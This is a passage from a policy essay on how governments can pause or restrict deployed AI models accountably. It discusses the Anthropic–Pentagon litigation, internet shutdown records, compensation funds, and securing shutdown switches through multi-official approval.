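or about 15%. An official who pauses the system at every alarm will be wrong roughly six times out of seven and will soon face pressure to ignore them. One who waits for certainty will let real faults continue. A better approach is to use the alarm to start a quick check, or a partial restriction, and to pause the whole system only if the check confirms the fault or the possible harm is extreme.

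The public usually knows much less about an AI system than its operator does. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that governments should disclose every AI system they use, what it is for and what data went into it, and should measure its effects. He found that even the public registers in Helsinki and Amsterdam lacked basic accuracy figures for many systems. Citizens cannot ask their council to pause a system they have never heard of, and they need to know more than its name and purpose to judge whether it should be paused.

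The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI systems can shape the preferences the public would use to judge them. If a chatbot that millions of people consult every day describes criticism of chatbots as hysteria, a poll showing little support for a pause is weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless. The essay doesn't conclude that democratic regulation is hopeless. A reasonable precaution is to collect some evidence from sources the system does not influence, such as hospital records or accident reports.

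Stopping one system may leave the policy behind it in place. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* (2026) describes an American policing programme in which officers visited people and often fined them for trivial offences such as overgrown grass. The people visited successfully contested the programme, in Pettit's sense, and a lawsuit stopped it in 2024, but similar technologies are spreading elsewhere in the country. Residents of those places have to bring their own challenges unless a legislature sets a general rule.

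### Answering for the decision

For citizens to have democratic control over a hosted model, the person who decides whether to stop it has to act under a law and answer to people who can remove or overrule them. A company's chief executive can stop the model within hours, and a general who seized the data centre might be able to as well, but neither power would by itself give citizens democratic control.

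For AI that the government itself uses, Bogiatzis-Gibbons draws on the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen's proposal for a separate "control" branch of government. Taiwan partly adopted the idea in its Control Yuan, which can impeach officials, carry out audits and require corrections. Sun did not want to leave impeachment to the legislature because he feared it would use the power too often when the president came from another party, and never when they were allies. Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a similar body that could stop or restrict AI systems within fixed limits. For countries that won't rewrite their constitutions, he suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can dismiss only for good cause.

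Officials should also have to answer for the pauses they decide against. A minister who stops a hospital's software will hear from angry doctors the same day. If the minister leaves a faulty system running, the harm may be spread over thousands of patients, and nobody may trace it to the decision. That gives ministers a reason to do nothing. A law could weaken that incentive by requiring them to record each serious request for a pause, along with their reasons for any refusal, and to publish those records after a year or two.

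## What stops a government from misusing these powers?

A minister who can stop an AI model could use that power to punish a critic or put pressure on another country. Even a well-meant order could shut down a service that people need, and a hacker who gained access to the controls could shut one down deliberately. Safeguards exist against all four dangers, but several work only after the damage has started.

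### Punishing a critic

Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows how hard retaliation is to prove. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might spy or commit sabotage, or to use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

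Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The First Amendment protects free speech, so Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures.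 The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway. But a Pentagon memo had partly based the risk label on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Just after applying the label, the Pentagon also told Anthropic that a deal was very close, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority, which agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The company had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. The third judge,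 Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute did not authorise the measure, so she did not need to decide the speech question.

The timing is weaker evidence of punishment than the majority suggests, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the government in the same statement. The ban on contractors' unrelated business is better evidence, since it did nothing to protect military systems. But the Washington judges were reviewing a narrower measure, Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a contract dispute explains much better.

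On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The exclusion under the second statute stands until the court rules otherwise.

Courts are also slow. Lin's first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, and she delayed its effect by another seven days. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so a ruling on the same schedule would have taken effect only after the model was back. One remedy is to make officials sign their full reasons before an order takes effect. The Pentagon wrote its memo after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Officials who want to punish a company would soon learn to write neutral reasons, but they would have to find those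 reasons before the order took effect.

### Does stopping a model restrict speech?

Judge Lin ruled on whether the government had punished Anthropic for what it said. She left open whether it had also discriminated against particular content or viewpoints. The case did not involve an order to stop a model from answering the public.

An order to geofence, rate-limit or revoke an AI model could restrict the speech of users, who use chatbots to find information and to write, and of developers, who choose how a model answers somewhat as an editor chooses what to print. An American court would almost certainly block an order suspending a chatbot for calling the government's budget dishonest. But courts usually tolerate rules against harmful conduct, such as a model breaking into a server, even if those rules incidentally restrict some speech.

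The June order was somewhere in between. Officials were worried about hacking, but the suspension also stopped people from using Fable 5 to write essays. The closest precedent is a dispute over export controls. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption code was speech and that requiring a licence to export it was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. An order that blocked only requests for hacking help would probably be much easier to defend than one that stopped every conversation.

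### The record of internet shutdowns

Governments have used emergency powers over communication far more often than any power over AI. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) links 125 of them to armed conflict and 64 to protests. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest shutdowns. Some governments also cut the internet during school exams.

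The count is good evidence that governments often use these powers against their own citizens, and that the powers are hard to take back, since 75 of the shutdowns continued into 2026. But it includes blocks on single platforms as well as blackouts, and some of the wartime cases were attacks on equipment rather than shutdown orders. It also doesn't measure how many people each shutdown affected. Democracies use these powers too. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, and the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) puts it far ahead of every other country over the longer period.

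Courts have sometimes ruled against internet shutdowns, but the rulings came late. In 2025, a West African regional court ruled that Senegal had acted unlawfully when it cut internet access in 2023.

Restrictions on AI could be harder to notice than an internet blackout. A government might get a provider to filter answers about one protest while everything else kept working. A law could require authorities to publish every order, but a government that hides blackouts would probably hide these orders too. Outsiders can partly check for filtering by asking a model the same questions from several countries and comparing the answers.

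### Losing access to a foreign model

Europe could do little about the June order except protest. On 14 June a European Commission spokesman said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty (News.at, *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic*, 2026). The next day the commissioner for digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). In Britain, a Labour MP cited the order as a warning about foreign suppliers. There is little sign that these protests sped up the models' return, since American organisations got Claude Mythos 5 back first.

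A country can also lose access without being the target. Rosson and Anthonio report that when Cameroon shut down its internet in 2025, connections failed in the neighbouring Central African Republic too.

Contracts can reduce a customer's losses when a government cuts off access to a model, but they don't keep the model running. A company in California cannot promise a French customer that it will disobey American law, and most contracts excuse a supplier whose government forbids delivery. The customer can still negotiate refunds, a copy of its data and as much notice as the law allows.

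An open-weight model on servers in France would keep running no matter what the US government ordered. It would lag behind the best closed models, which hardly matters for a physiotherapist's appointment app but could matter to a hospital's security team.

France still depends on other countries for its AI. Its data centres mostly use American-designed chips, and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the US could refuse to sell it more chips and China could stop the release of new versions of the models. But neither could easily switch off what France had already installed. If the chips had expiring licences, whoever issued the licences could shut down data centres in every country that bought the chips. Governments would therefore have good reason to refuse the scheme unless several countries shared control of the licences.

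### When an essential service stops

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update in less than two hours, but repairing many of the machines by hand took days. The effects of a mistaken order to stop a widely used model could spread just as quickly, and restarting the model would not immediately clear the backlog of delayed work.

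Customers would probably bear the losses if a public order disrupted an AI service. After the CrowdStrike outage, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million. A provider acting on a public order would have an even stronger defence, and suing the government is difficult because American law protects most official policy judgements from claims for damages.

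For some services, the losses would be small enough for a public fund to cover. The hospital that drafts its discharge letters with a model would need 100 extra hours of doctors' time each day without it. Over 18 days, at €80 an hour, that comes to €144,000. A thousand such hospitals would lose €144 million.

It would be better for the fund to pay essential services after any suspension, provided that they had a tested backup. Paying only for mistaken orders would give officials a reason never to admit a mistake. Without the backup requirement, the fund would reward services that had not prepared. Money is also a poor remedy if a patient dies while an ambulance service is sorting calls by hand.

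### Attacks on the switch

In August 2023, somebody stopped about 20 trains in north-west Poland by broadcasting the railway's emergency stop signal. The signal was a short series of radio tones with no password. That made sense for accidents, since any driver could quickly stop every train nearby, but so could anyone else with a suitable radio.

A remote switch for a major AI model would be a valuable target. An attacker could forge a shutdown order, steal an official's credentials or trick an employee into shutting the model down. A hostile state might do this on the first day of a war, when hospitals and power companies would most need the model. Someone who wanted a dangerous model to keep running could block a real shutdown order.

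The Pentagon worried about a similar danger from Anthropic itself, warning in a memo that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found this impossible. The military and its cloud suppliers test each model before installing it, and Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down afterwards. An order to Anthropic could not stop those copies either, so the government would have to send the order to whoever runs them.

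A local switch for stopping the model would also suit a hospital or an electricity grid. The operator would control the switch and have a legal duty to use it on receiving a valid order. Stopping a model at 100 sites would take longer than with one central switch, but nobody could stop them all with one stolen password.

Where a central switch is necessary, several people should have to approve its use. Suppose that each of five officials has a 5% chance of losing control of their key to an attacker in a given year. If one official could act alone, the attacker would need only that official's key. If any three of the five had to agree, the chance that an attacker obtained enough keys would be

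10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 860. This need not slow a real order. If each official can be reached within ten minutes 90% of the time, at least three of the five will answer 99% of the time. Requiring all five would reduce that to 59%. The calculation assumes that the officials' keys fail independently, which would be false if all five used the same faulty software or believed the same forged report.

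Drills should include false orders, so that staff practise refusing as well as obeying. Logs cannot prevent a false order, but they show who gave it. A court or auditor should hold a copy of the logs, because otherwise the people who misused the switch might be able to erase the evidence.

### What a fair process needs

Most safeguards a company or its customers would want can still apply in an emergency, though some have to wait until the model is off.

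| Requirement | If there is no time | If the evidence is secret |
|---|---|---|
| A published standard | No delay, since it exists beforehand | The test stays public |
| Evidence | A short summary with the order, the rest within days | The company sees what is unclassified, and a judge with security clearance sees everything |
| The least restrictive measure | Officials may start broadly and narrow the order later | The judge checks whether a narrower one would work |
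| An expiry date | No delay | The date stays public |
| Quick review | The hearing follows the order | Part of the hearing is closed |
| A report to the legislature | Within a week | A closed committee gets the secret part |
| Terms for return | Within days, once investigators know the cause | The company must see them even if the public cannot |

A published standard cannot cover every danger in advance. A law could therefore let officials act outside the standard for a few days, but require a judge's approval for anything longer.

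Lin's August ruling is a useful starting point for rules on evidence. Before the government labels an organisation a national security risk, it must normally give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply. It can skip these steps if the case is truly urgent, for example when a suspected terrorist group would move its money after a warning. In Anthropic's case, a reply would have corrected the memo's central mistake about remote access. Secrecy was no obstacle to disclosing the evidence, since the government later filed the whole record publicly. The government would have a much stronger case for acting first and hearing the company afterwards if a model were currently helping fraud gangs.

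Judges in both cases asked about narrower measures. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude, and her March order left it free to do so (Lin, 2026). The Washington judges asked whether the Pentagon had less intrusive ways to end the relationship, according to Notice & Comment, a legal blog. Officials who stop a deployed model entirely should have to explain why blocking one function or a group of accounts would not be enough. If they don't yet know, a two-day full stop may be reasonable while they find out.

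Judges reviewing an order should face a deadline, as the company does. The Washington court took four weeks to reject Anthropic's emergency request to suspend its exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. When an order stops a model that thousands of hospitals use, the judges should also hear from the hospitals.

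If an order expires unless a court extends it, a dangerous model could return to use because the judge needed more time. Allowing one extension of a few days would reduce that risk without letting the order run indefinitely. The report to the legislature would be most useful before the order expires, while members could still object to a renewal.

The conditions for restoring a suspended model should cover only the danger named in the suspension order. Otherwise a government could suspend a model over a security flaw and restore it only after the company accepted an unrelated military contract. If officials discovered a second danger during the suspension, they would have to issue a new order with its own reasons.
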